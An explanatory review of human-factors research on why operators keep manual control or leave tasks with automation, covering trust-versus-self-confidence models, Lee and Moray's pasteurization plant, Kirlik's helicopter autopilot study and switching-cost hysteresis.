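# Why operators keep control when they feel capable, and leave it with automation once it is handed over

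## Two tendencies in sharing control with a machine

Many jobs include tasks that either a person or a machine can do. Pilots can fly a descent by hand or engage the autopilot, and drivers can keep their own distance from the car ahead or leave that to adaptive cruise control. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have long examined how designers should divide such tasks. Experiments that let people choose the division themselves repeatedly find that they tend to keep a task they feel able to do, and that they often leave a task with the machine once it has been handed over.

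Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, gave students at Bradley University three tasks at once on one screen. The main task was to keep the water in two reservoirs between 25 and 75 units while water drained at random moments. If a level went 20 units past either limit, the system shut down for an emergency reset. The students also had to watch four gauges, pressing a gauge's key whenever its marker rose above 75, and two green bars, clicking on a bar when it turned red.

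The computer could take over only the gauges, and in one version of the experiment the students decided when it did. Pressing a key marked "AU/M" handed the gauges to the computer, and pressing it again returned them to the student. A small display showed which mode was on. A student with a reservoir draining and a bar turning red had to decide whether to press the key and later, when things had calmed down, whether to press it again.

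### Manual control, automation and transfers

The student is the operator, the person responsible for a task that either they or a machine can carry out. The gauges are under manual control while the student resets them. A transfer of control is a switch from the operator to the machine or back. In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) apply the idea to cars, where a transfer shifts control of steering or speed between the driver and the automation.

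In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) distinguishes trading control, in which the person and the computer take turns at a function, from sharing control, in which both work on it at once, as when a lane-keeping system adds torque to the driver's steering. The two tendencies concern trading. In Inagaki's airliner example, pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during takeoff, may leave vertical navigation to automation in the climb, and often hand over both in cruise. They may take one back for the descent.

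Systems differ in who or what can start a transfer of control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines adaptable automation as automation that the human can activate or adjust while the system is running. Adaptive automation changes by itself under conditions the designers set beforehand, such as the time or the operator's performance or state. The "AU/M" key made Montgomery's gauges adaptable. Other versions of the experiment were adaptive, because the computer took over the gauges when the student's performance slipped. Adaptable automation leaves the decision with the person, but Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (2024) that adjusting it is one more task for a pilot who may already have too many.

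Researchers do not use the terms uniformly. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, apply "adaptive" to both kinds and treat the operator's command as one of several triggers. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from the word in a study's title whether the operator or the system triggered the change.

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does. Inagaki reproduces a ten-point scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the two tendencies. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If a handover followed these rules, an operator who did nothing would keep the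 task at level 5 and lose it at level 6, so the same inaction would look like a wish for control in one system and a wish to give up the work in the other.

### What the two labels cover

Status-quo retention means leaving a task with whoever has it now. An operator in manual control therefore keeps the task, as when the student goes on resetting gauges by hand although the key is within reach. Immediate shedding means giving a task to the automation at the first opportunity, or letting it go as soon as the machine makes the transfer, and in either case not taking it back. Neither is a standard term in human-factors research. Both terms describe behaviour whatever its cause, so an operator who keeps the gauges out of pride and one who does so after careful calculation both show status-quo retention.

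The labels overlap, because an operator who sheds a task and never takes it back is also leaving it with its current holder. A general reluctance to change could therefore explain both keeping a manual task and leaving an automated one alone. It cannot explain the quick handover at the start of shedding, since a person reluctant to change would have kept the task. The term "persistence in automation" is narrower and means leaving a task automated after the reason for automating it has passed, as when the reservoirs are steady again but the computer is still handling the gauges.

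*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant and could easily switch each of three subsystems between manual and automatic control. Some participants leaned towards manual control and others towards automation, and within a session they rarely switched, even after a subsystem failed. These findings show status-quo retention in both directions and no sign of a rush to hand over control.

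Montgomery's evidence for persistence is less direct. In an earlier pilot study, the computer automated the gauges when performance dropped, and the operator decided when to take them back. The gauges were automated for so much of the time that Montgomery concluded operators "tended to leave" them that way.

### Four events that a tally of time runs together

Total time in automation doesn't measure how often operators hand over control or how long they leave it with the computer each time. If the computer is in charge of the gauges for 50 of 100 screen updates, the operator may have handed them over once, halfway through, and never reclaimed them, or handed them over ten times and reclaimed them after five updates each time. Researchers need a record of individual events to distinguish these two patterns.

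An operator who chooses to hand over control decides when to do it and presses the key without being prompted. Accepting an offered handover takes less initiative, because the machine provides the prompt and determines its timing. Lu and colleagues still count an accepted suggestion as a driver-initiated transfer, because the driver makes the decision. That is sensible for settling who was responsible, but it is too coarse for explaining behaviour, since it groups a driver who thought of handing over with one who would never have thought of it without the prompt. Where the computer simply takes the task, as it did in some of Montgomery's conditions, the operator makes no decision about the handover, so only what the operator does afterwards is informative.

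Lu and colleagues classify completed transitions and exclude failed ones, so their scheme leaves out drivers who decline a transfer or never think of making one. Status-quo retention, in which an operator leaves a task automated, consists of these missing transfers. To measure it, a researcher has to count the occasions when a transfer was possible and worthwhile, as well as the transfers that took place.

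Some operators leave a task automated without realising it. They may commit a mode error, which means acting as if an automated task were under manual control, or the reverse. Montgomery counted one kind of mode error, in which students pressed keys for the gauges while the computer was managing them. A student who did this had lost track of the mode, and so had probably not decided to leave the gauges automated.

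To take a task back, an operator must notice that circumstances have changed and then resume work the automation has been doing. Lu and colleagues distinguish optional transfers, such as switching off cruise control in light traffic, from mandatory ones, such as taking over because the automation has failed. Simulator researchers have concentrated on takeovers that the automation initiates, in which the driver must brake or steer within a set time after a warning. How well a driver responds to a warning is weak evidence of whether the same driver would have taken over without one.

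### When rare switching would be a bias

An operator who seldom switches between manual and automatic control may be making a mistake or may be right. Every transfer has a switching cost, c, which is the time, effort and risk of error it adds. Let G be the expected gain, over the rest of the work, from having the machine do the task instead of the person. An operator in manual control should hand the task over only if G is greater than c, and an operator whose task is automated should take it back only if G is less than −c. If G is between −c and c, it is best to leave the task where it is.

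If the machine would earn 6 points more than the person and each transfer of control loses 10, an operator in manual control would lose 4 points by handing over, and an operator whose task is automated would lose 16 by taking it back. Both should leave control where it is, although they have the same skill, machine and workload. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives switching conditions of this general kind, which account for the loss from switching as well as the relative merits of human and autonomous control. Such a rule would lead to infrequent switching.

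Calling an operator's choice biased therefore requires a standard that shows what was lost by the choice or how it went wrong. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the usual terms, "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. Dzindolet and colleagues judge both by comparing the operator with a rational decision maker, who relies on an automated aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss, and otherwise ignores it.

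Their own experiments had participants look at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judge whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Participants saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, with each correct decision earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among participants who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own decisions.

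That is disuse if measured by the money participants gave up, and the effort of switching can hardly justify it, because choosing the detector took no more effort than choosing oneself. But little money was at stake. A participant who erred on 40 of 200 slides could expect eight correct answers in ten, worth $4.00, while a detector that erred on 20 could expect to earn $4.50. The result also doesn't show that participants were attached to the current arrangement, because all of them had been making the decisions themselves, and the experiment had no comparison group that started with the detector making them.

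Whether operators seem to keep manual control too long can depend on whether they are judged by performance or by points. In Montgomery's first experiment, students who controlled the "AU/M" key themselves kept the gauges mostly in manual control. They missed more gauge events than students did under some of the versions in which the computer stepped in, so by that measure they kept control too long. But a gauge reset earned 20 points only if the student made it, and Montgomery had told the students that they could score more by keeping the gauges, provided they stayed accurate and avoided emergency resets. By points, they did well, averaging 1,714 against 1,367 in the version that automated the gauges most readily. When Montgomery recalculated the scores to credit the computer's resets too, the averages were nearly equal, at 1,872 and 1,869. It would be unfair to call these students biased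 towards manual control, because they were following the scoring rules.

The benchmark should also assume no more knowledge than the operator had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people who make the final decision after receiving an AI system's recommendation with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It separates two losses, one from following the recommendation too often or too rarely, and the other from failing to tell when it should be followed. The same distinction applies to transfers of control. An operator who cannot see that the automation has begun to perform badly will take the task back too late, and the display may be at fault.

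Another benchmark needs no agreed score. Half the operators start in manual control and half start with the task automated, with everything else the same and everyone free to switch. If the groups still differ later in who has the task, the starting arrangement has influenced the choice. This is the most direct test of status-quo retention as a bias, but switching costs limit it. When G lies between −c and c, rational operators will also keep the arrangement they started with. The test is convincing only if the switching cost is close to zero, or if the machine's advantage or disadvantage is clearly larger than that cost.

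There are four competing explanations for the two tendencies. The first is that operators weigh their trust in the machine against their self-confidence, meaning their belief in their ability to do the task manually. The second is that they don't switch because switching takes time and effort. The third is that they prefer the current arrangement simply because it is the current one. The fourth is that their attention lapses, so they don't consider switching when they could.

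## The view that operators weigh trust against confidence in themselves

On the simplest account, operators automate a task when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in their own ability to do it, and otherwise keep it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

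The comparison explains differences that trust alone would not. Lee and See review a study of a car navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where self-confidence was high, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another study, by Victor Riley, students tended to be more self-confident than pilots, to distrust the automation and to be less willing to give it tasks.

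On this view, an operator who feels capable and has a mediocre machine should stay in manual control, even without any fondness for it. Trust also seems to respond to what the machine can do. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. If self-confidence follows competence in the same way, comparing trust with self-confidence is a sensible way for operators to estimate whether they or the machine would do the job better.

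### Lee and Moray's pasteurization plant

The main evidence comes from the simulated orange juice plant that John Lee and Neville Moray used in the early 1990s. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with it. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version in which the operator controlled a feedstock pump, a steam pump and a heater, and tried to make as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it.

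Occasionally, under either manual or automatic control, a subsystem developed a fault that made its output differ from its setting. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), an Air Force report that adapted Lee and Moray's equations to fighter pilots, gives the average fault sizes as 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent. With a 20 per cent fault, a pump set to 50 might run at about 40 or 60. Participants rated their trust in the automation and their self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

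In the first experiment, trust changed gradually, and the effect of a fault spread over several trials. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4, and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. Each step of t is six minutes. The first term carries over more than half of the previous trust rating. If the largest fault appears and persists while performance holds steady, trust is 2.96 points below its starting level after one interval, 3.46 after two and 3.75 after three, and it eventually settles 4.13 points below. If the fault disappears after one interval, trust is still half a point low in the next. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding ratings and faults from further back did not improve the fit.

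Lee and Moray proposed that the choice between manual and automatic control depends on both trust and self-confidence, based on how operators changed strategy when faults occurred. Lee's second experiment supported this, as participants' ratings of trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how they divided the work. A time-series model that combined these ratings with individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. The model also described participants' use of automation in the third experiment, which involved different faults.

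Two further findings support this view. Lee and See report that trust in a given controller was independent of self-confidence, and that a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. If both ratings had merely reflected a participant's general mood, the difference between them would have told the researchers nothing. Gao and Lee report that operators tended to automate completely when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and to work entirely by hand when the reverse was true. Operators seldom used the automation for only part of a trial, which is how they would behave if they chose by comparing trust with self-confidence.

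### Past use and individual bias

The range from 60.9 to 86.5 per cent is impressive, but it does not measure how much trust and self-confidence explain. The model contains more than the comparison between them. In the form that Raeth and Reising give, with simpler symbols, it is:

A(t) = φA(t−1) + a[T(t) − S(t)] + bB + noise

A is the percentage of the work that is automated, S is self-confidence and B is the operator's individual bias. The coefficients a and b set how much weight the comparison between trust and self-confidence and the individual bias have, respectively. The autoregressive term φA(t−1) makes present use depend on past use. If φ is above zero, an operator who automated the last trial will automate more of this one than an operator who worked by hand but has the same trust, self-confidence and bias.

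When people rarely switch between manual and automatic control, as in these experiments, their past use can predict much of their later use. For example, an operator might work manually for 15 trials and then automate the next 15. A forecast that each trial will repeat the one before would be wrong only once in 29 predictions and would account for about 86 per cent of the variance, without using any information about trust. Lee and Moray's participants may have behaved quite differently from this hypothetical operator, but the example shows why a high figure for the whole model cannot be credited solely to the comparison between trust and self-confidence.

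Lee and See take the time-series results as evidence that reliance, like trust, has inertia. The amount of inertia is harder to establish. Raeth and Reising gave past use a weight of 0.10 in their simulated pilots, but they chose that number to test their model and did not estimate it from people's behaviour.

The bias term represents an operator's steady preference for manual or automatic control. In Lee's third experiment, these biases corresponded to participants' general attitudes towards automation, so they were probably more than residual error. Because of these biases, two operators with the same ratings of trust and self-confidence may still choose differently, so comparing the ratings is not enough to predict their choices. Parasuraman and Riley list large individual differences among the reasons automation use is hard to predict.

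The evidence for a bias towards manual control comes from a conference paper, not from the equation itself. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. They found that when disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control. The rest carried on manually even when this led to catastrophic failure. The effort of pressing keys could not explain this, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than giving a manual command. Lee and Moray concluded that operators had a "bias towards persisting with manual control".

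This looks more like operators staying with the current mode of control than continually comparing their own ability with the automation's. The comparison alone could explain it only if their self-confidence stayed above their trust while the plant was failing under their control, which is possible, particularly if they blamed the disturbance and not themselves.

The same operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, so they were willing to change modes, and more willing to leave automation than to enter it. Operators in Lee and Moray's experiments otherwise rarely switched after a failure, perhaps because they could choose to keep using a controller that delivered 20 per cent too much, unlike one that had stopped working.

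Later data from the plant suggest the opposite bias. Gao and Lee modelled an experiment in which 24 people ran the plant in four-minute trials, and they describe a leaning towards automation. In the curve they fitted to their simulated operators, equal trust and self-confidence give about a 61 per cent chance of automatic control. But every trial began in automatic mode, so a participant who had no opinion about automation and left the mode unchanged would have appeared to favour it. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the situation, and the starting mode is one plausible reason.

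### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model makes it easier to see what each ingredient contributes. The numbers are made up for illustration and do not come from any experiment. Let the probability that an operator automates the next stretch of work be

1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x = −1 + (trust − self-confidence) + 2 if the task was automated before.

The −1 represents a leaning towards manual control, and the 2 represents the effect of past use. When trust equals self-confidence, an operator in manual control has x = −1 and a 0.27 probability of using automation. If the task is already automated, x = 1 and the probability is 0.73.

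| Trust minus self-confidence | Probability of automating, from manual control | Probability of automating, from automation |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

An operator whose trust and self-confidence are equal would make nearly four such choices, on average, before changing mode, whichever mode they started in. When the difference between trust and self-confidence is between −1 and 1, the operator is more likely than not to stay in the current mode. A penalty for switching would also keep operators in their current mode over a similar range, so a good fit for this kind of model does not explain why past use matters.

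If past use has no effect, the 2 drops out and both columns become the manual one. At equal ratings, the operator still tends to keep the task because of the −1, but an operator who has handed it over has a 73 per cent chance of taking it back at the next opportunity. Weighing trust against self-confidence, with a leaning towards manual control, is therefore enough to make operators tend to keep control, but it makes them unlikely to leave the task with automation once they have handed it over.

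The model also shows why an observer needs to see operators in both modes. If the observer sees only manual control, a probability of 0.27 could reflect either a lasting preference for working by hand or a reluctance to change the current mode. The observer can tell which only by seeing what operators do after they hand control to the automation.

### When self-confidence is too high

If operators choose by comparing the automation's ability with their own, they will choose badly when they misjudge their own. In the illustration, an operator with trust of 7 and a justified self-confidence of 6 has a 0.5 chance of switching from manual control to automation. If overconfidence raises that 6 to 8, the chance falls to 0.12.

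Dzindolet and colleagues make this kind of error central to their framework of automation use. They propose that people compare how reliable they think an automated aid is with how reliable they think they are, and they call the result the aid's perceived utility. Improving the aid should therefore not change whether people use it until they believe it is more reliable than they are. They expect operators to overestimate their own ability, based on social psychology research showing that people exaggerate their share of a group's work and the number of tasks they can finish in a given time.

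Lee and See describe a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation was modelled on the participants' own behaviour. The automation performed exactly as well as the participants did, but they had more confidence in themselves than in it.

The camouflaged-soldier experiments fit this pattern, since most participants preferred their own decisions to those of a better detector. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a study by Moes and others in which 67 per cent of students ignored an aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. In later work, repeated feedback about the detector's superior performance reduced disuse. This feedback result is useful evidence because the researchers changed what participants knew and their choices changed in response, whereas the ratings in the pasteurization plant were only correlated with use.

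Before the task, participants expected the detector to make far fewer errors than a human helper, about 14 on 200 slides compared with about 46. Given those expectations, most people should have been keen to rely on the detector. Lee and See suggest that high expectations can lead to disuse, because people who expect near-perfect performance turn against the automation when they find that it makes mistakes. By the time participants chose whose decisions would count, they had seen plenty of the detector's answers.

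Participants' written reasons only partly support the idea that they compared trust in the aid with confidence in themselves. In one experiment, 23 per cent justified disuse by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others may have felt the same without writing it, but some gave other reasons. Among students who learned that the aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71 per cent explained that relying on it would not have earned them more. This gave them no reason to prefer either option, yet they still chose to rely on themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that self-reliance gave them an illusion of control. Some participants, including nine (17 per cent) of those with an automated aid, also felt morally obliged to rely on their own work. In the illustration, motives like these would be part of the −1, and more accurate self-confidence would not change them.

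Participants made the opposite error when they saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They erred on 27 per cent of the slides that it got wrong and 13 per cent of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as relying on it too much. The pattern was the same whether the detector was accurate 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. People who were weighing its reliability against their own should have relied more on a more accurate detector. Dzindolet and colleagues think that participants used the answer as a shortcut, in which case they did little weighing.

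Operators may also have too little confidence in themselves, depending on the task. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate themselves better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) apply this finding to automation in *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams*. They propose that a task's difficulty strongly influences whether people delegate it, and they explore cognitive aids that make a task seem less difficult as a way to reduce overreliance.

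Under this proposal, operators following the same rule could err in both directions. Suppose an operator gets an easy task right 90 per cent of the time and a machine gets it right 93 per cent of the time. If the operator believes their own figure is 95, they will keep the task, even though the machine is more accurate. On a hard task, suppose the operator is right 60 per cent of the time and the machine 55. If the operator believes their own figure is 50, they will hand the task over, even though they are more accurate than the machine.

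The reasoning has a gap, because the better-than-average effect concerns comparisons with other people. Someone who feels worse than most people at a hard task may think the task is hard for a machine too. The effect carries over to automation only if difficulty lowers people's confidence in themselves more than it lowers their trust in the machine.

### Why a task would stay automated

This account has a harder time explaining why operators leave control with automation once they have handed it over. A student in Montgomery's experiment might hand over the gauges because both reservoirs are draining and they doubt that they can manage everything at once. When the water is steady again, the doubt should lift. If the student's self-confidence returns to its old level and their trust in the automation has not changed, the same rule that led them to hand over the gauges should now lead them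 to take the gauges back.

The slow change of trust helps explain some cases. An operator who has lost trust in a faulty controller will stay in manual control for a while after it is repaired, because the earlier distrust persists. Riley predicted, in comments to Raeth and Reising, that a pilot who can do the task by hand will turn failing automation off quickly but turn it back on more slowly once it recovers. But this only explains why operators stay in manual control. Slow trust could keep a task automated only if the machine got worse while the operator still trusted it, so it does not explain the student's case, in which the gauges were working perfectly well.

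A second possibility is that the handover itself changes what the operator learns. Lee and See point out that people can usually judge automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, only while they are using it. An operator who distrusts it will not use it, and so sees nothing that could restore trust. Using it, however, may lead an operator to trust it more and check it less. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation less often when they trusted it, which fits this last step. Two people who differ slightly at the start could therefore end up with one doing everything by hand and the other automating everything, even if neither is attached to the current arrangement.

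Self-confidence might also change. Operators can observe their manual performance only when working manually. Gao and Lee plotted average ratings from six participants and found that self-confidence rose markedly when they took manual control during automation faults. Practice seems to build confidence, but this does not show that confidence falls when practice stops.

Gao and Lee's own model has a different implication, because the simulated operator's belief in their manual ability drifts back towards its initial level while a task is automated. An operator who had grown confident through practice would gradually lose that gain, which favours leaving the task automated. But if the operator handed over after a bad spell, their confidence would recover and they would become more inclined to take the task back. The data hardly test this part of the model, because changing the speed of the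 drift improved the fit by 5 per cent in one of the four conditions and not at all in the others.

The same model provides the clearest sign that the comparison needs something added. Gao and Lee let trust and self-confidence evolve from trial to trial and treat the difference between them as the operator's preference. The simulated operator leaves automation only when self-confidence exceeds trust by a set margin, and returns only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. They varied the margin for one condition of the experiment with the other settings fixed:

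- With no margin, simulated operators swapped modes far more often than real ones, and the model accounted for 6 per cent of the variance.
- With a margin of 0.27 on the model's scale, it accounted for 79 per cent.
- With a margin of 0.7, the first choice became permanent and the figure dropped to 4 per cent.

Gao and Lee chose the settings partly by searching for a good fit, so the 79 per cent is not a successful prediction. The model's failure without a margin is more informative, because people who switched whenever trust overtook self-confidence, or the reverse, would have switched much more than these participants did. Gao and Lee interpret the margin as deliberation, which takes longer when a decision is important, complex or risky. The equations would work equally well if the margin represented the effort of switching or a preference for the existing mode.

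The account can therefore accommodate persistence in automation if past use has its own effect, or if the handover widens the gap between trust and self-confidence. In the illustration, these routes can give identical results. If past use has no effect but self-confidence falls by two points after the handover, an operator who began with equal ratings again has x = 1 and a 73 per cent chance of leaving the task automated. A two-point rise in trust would give the same result.

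Ratings taken just before and just after a handover could separate the routes. If self-confidence has fallen or trust has risen, the operator may still be following the comparison. If neither has changed and the operator still leaves the task with the machine, past use is having an effect beyond the comparison. Lee and Moray's time series needed a term for past use even with trust and self-confidence already in the equation, which suggests such an effect. This inference is not secure, because a rating from 1 to 10 measures trust roughly, and what an operator did in the last trial may contain information about their trust that the rating missed.

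## The view that staying put is reasonable because switching is costly

Past use of automation could affect present use because changing modes takes work. An operator in manual control must do that work to use the automation, while one who has already engaged it does not. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence could therefore reasonably make different choices.

An operator who hands a task to an aid has to program the aid, engage it and later disengage it. Kirlik (1993) argued in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* that this extra work can outweigh the benefits, so a well-adapted operator may leave a useful aid unused. Kirlik (1991) had made the same point in a NASA report, *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks*, using the example of multiplication. A computer multiplies millions of times faster than a person,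 but someone who needs 28 × 34 once won't save time by writing a program for it.

### Five pilots who did not use the autopilot as planned

The argument grew out of a surprising result in an experiment where five people each flew a simulated scout helicopter over 100 square miles of partly forested country in 30-minute sessions. They scored points by finding cargo, bringing it home and engaging enemy craft. Each pilot also commanded four friendly helicopters by typing instructions into a text editor. Pilots could not fly while typing, so the scout coasted to a stop unless the autopilot was on.

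The pilot engaged the autopilot by marking a destination on a map with a cursor and pressing a button. The autopilot steered around the trees, but its top speed was 75 per cent of the manual maximum and it used more fuel. The experimenters expected pilots to engage it before typing and to resume manual control afterwards.

None of the five did so. Two left the autopilot on almost all the time, and one almost always flew by hand. The other two used both modes but were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times. Kirlik noticed informally that they tended to fly by hand where navigation was tight and the map cursor was too coarse to mark the right spot.

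The expected strategy was probably unattractive because engaging the autopilot was slow. It took 5 to 10 seconds, and a typing session lasted 5 to 15, so a pilot might spend twice as long engaging the autopilot as using it. Disengaging took only about a second. Some typing was also urgent, and delaying it made the pilot more likely to lose a friendly helicopter for the rest of the session.

### When the autopilot was worth engaging

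Kirlik used a Markov decision process to find out what an ideal pilot would have done. In this kind of model, someone moves between states, and what happens next depends only on the current state and the action chosen there. The helicopter model has four states, because the pilot is either flying manually or using the autopilot, and either has typing to do or doesn't. In every state, the pilot chooses which mode to use.

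With the autopilot on, the pilot earns 1 point per second, whether or not they are typing. Under manual control, the pilot earns M points per second when there is no typing to do, and nothing when there is. A perfect manual pilot could reach an M of about 2. While engaging the autopilot, the pilot earns nothing and, if typing is waiting, loses P points for each second of delay. Kirlik used an algorithm to find which choices would earn the most points on average over a long session.

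Three quantities stayed fixed: typing sessions averaged 10 seconds, the gaps between them averaged 40, and disengaging took 1. Kirlik varied M, P and the time needed to engage the autopilot, here called s. With these values, the long-run earnings per second of the main strategies are simple to work out:

- Always using the autopilot earns 1.
- Always flying by hand earns 40M/50, or 0.8M.
- Using the autopilot only for typing earns (40M + 10 − Ps)/(51 + s).

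The last formula describes one full cycle, with 40 seconds of manual flying, s seconds of engaging the autopilot, 10 of typing and 1 of disengaging. A pilot with an M of 1.4 earns 1.12 by flying by hand throughout. If engaging takes one second and typing can wait without penalty, the pilot earns 1.27 by using the autopilot for typing. If engaging takes 8 seconds, roughly the real figure, the pilot earns 1.12, the same as by hand. If each second of delay also loses the pilot 5 points, the result falls to 0.44.

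An aid of this kind is therefore most useful when the operator can engage it quickly, when interruptions are long compared with the time needed to engage it, and when those interruptions can wait. At a penalty of 5 points per second, switching for each interruption is worthwhile only if engaging the aid takes a second or less. Otherwise, the best strategy is to use the autopilot throughout if M is below 1.25 and manual control throughout if M is above 1.25. The two pilots who stayed with the autopilot and the one who stayed in manual control could all have been right, if their flying skills differed in this way.

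The calculations also produce a case of persistence in automation. Suppose M is 1.2, engaging takes 8 seconds and there is no penalty for delay. The best strategy is to fly by hand until the first typing session, engage the autopilot and never take control back. Taking it back would earn an extra 0.2 points per second over the next 40 seconds, or 8 points, but the pilot would lose about 1 point disengaging the autopilot and 8 more engaging it again for the next session. None of the five pilots followed this strategy, but it shows that persistence need not be a mistake, even for a pilot who flies better than the autopilot whenever there is no typing to do.

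The model can justify the pilots' behaviour, but it doesn't show why they chose it. There were only five pilots, and Kirlik identified the relevant costs after seeing what they had done. P was also a guess, because nobody could measure precisely how many points a delayed command was worth.

### The zone of no switching

The basic switching rule compared a total gain, G, with a single switching cost, c. A fuller version has separate costs for engaging and disengaging the automation, and accounts for how long the situation will last. Let a be the gain per minute from automation over manual control, which is negative when the operator does better. Let T be the situation's duration in minutes, E the cost of engaging the automation, and D the cost of disengaging it.

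Handing over brings a gain of aT and costs E, so an operator in manual control should hand over if

aT > E, which means a > E/T.

Taking the task back brings −aT and costs D, so an operator whose task is automated should take it back if

−aT > D, which means a < −D/T.

When a lies between −D/T and E/T, neither change is worth its cost. This no-switching zone has width (E + D)/T.

With T = 3, E = 6 and D = 12, the operator should hand over when a is above 2 and take back when a is below −4. If a is −3, an operator in manual control should stay there, because automation would do worse and engaging it would lose another 6 points. An operator whose task is already automated should also leave it that way, even though automation does it less well, because taking it back would gain 9 points over the three minutes but lose 12 in switching.

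A brief disturbance can therefore have a lasting effect. Suppose a is −3 for three minutes, rises to 3 during a three-minute busy spell, and then returns to −3 for another three minutes. An operator who begins in manual control should hand over during the busy spell and leave the task automated when it ends, even though conditions are then the same as at the start.

The zone depends on both the costs and the time available, as these invented cases show:

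| Case | T | E | D | Hand over when a is above | Take back when a is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | 6 | 12 | 2 | −4 |
| A longer situation | 12 | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Slow to engage, quick to disengage | 3 | 12 | 1.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| One key press either way | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

When automation is slow to engage and quick to disengage, like the helicopter's, an operator should hold on to manual control and take the task back readily. High disengagement costs instead favour staying with automation. Switching costs can thus explain either tendency, but when one cost is much larger than the other, they should not produce both equally in the same system. An operator who expects to need the automation again soon must also include the cost of re-engaging it when deciding whether to take the task back, as in the helicopter example with an M of 1.2.

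Economists have studied the same pattern in firms. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, examined when a firm should enter or leave a market if the price of its product keeps changing at random. The firm should enter above one price, leave below a lower one, and stay as it is between the two. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* adds that the gap between these prices tends to widen as the firm's unrecoverable costs rise.

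Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable than the simple derivation implies. In the earlier example, with T = 3, E = 6 and D = 12, if a is equally likely to be 6 or −1 for the next three minutes, its average is 2.5. This is above the threshold of 2, and handing over at once brings an expected net gain of 1.5 points. But if the operator can find out the true value by waiting half a minute, they can hand over only if a is 6, which brings a net gain of 9 points half the time, or 4.5 on average. An operator who seems slow to hand over may be waiting for information that is worth more than the lost half-minute.

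Waiting is less valuable when switching is easy, because the operator can undo a mistake, but it may still have some value. Dixit (1991) found in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* that lasting effects of temporary changes remain important even when reversing a decision costs little. If conditions keep fluctuating, easy switching should narrow the zone in which operators stay put, but some of it may remain.

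### Workload after a transition

The time spent pressing buttons may be only part of the burden of switching. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan's 2023 dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports three studies with 40 people each. Participants used a NASA simulation in which one person tracks a target with a joystick while monitoring a system, answering radio messages and managing pumps.

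The first study varied how demanding the work was, and the second compared manual with automatic tracking in separate ten-minute runs. Only the third switched between modes during a run, using a timer that changed the tracking mode every five minutes over a 20-minute session. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, so Rowan compared participants' pupil size before and after each change.

Rowan compared pupil size in equal periods before and after a transition. Pupils were significantly wider afterwards over periods of 5, 15 or 30 seconds, but not over periods of 60 seconds or more. Rowan concluded that a transition can raise workload for up to 30 seconds, even when the automation is meant to reduce it. The figure is approximate, because averaging over a full minute would dilute a rise that lasted only a few seconds.

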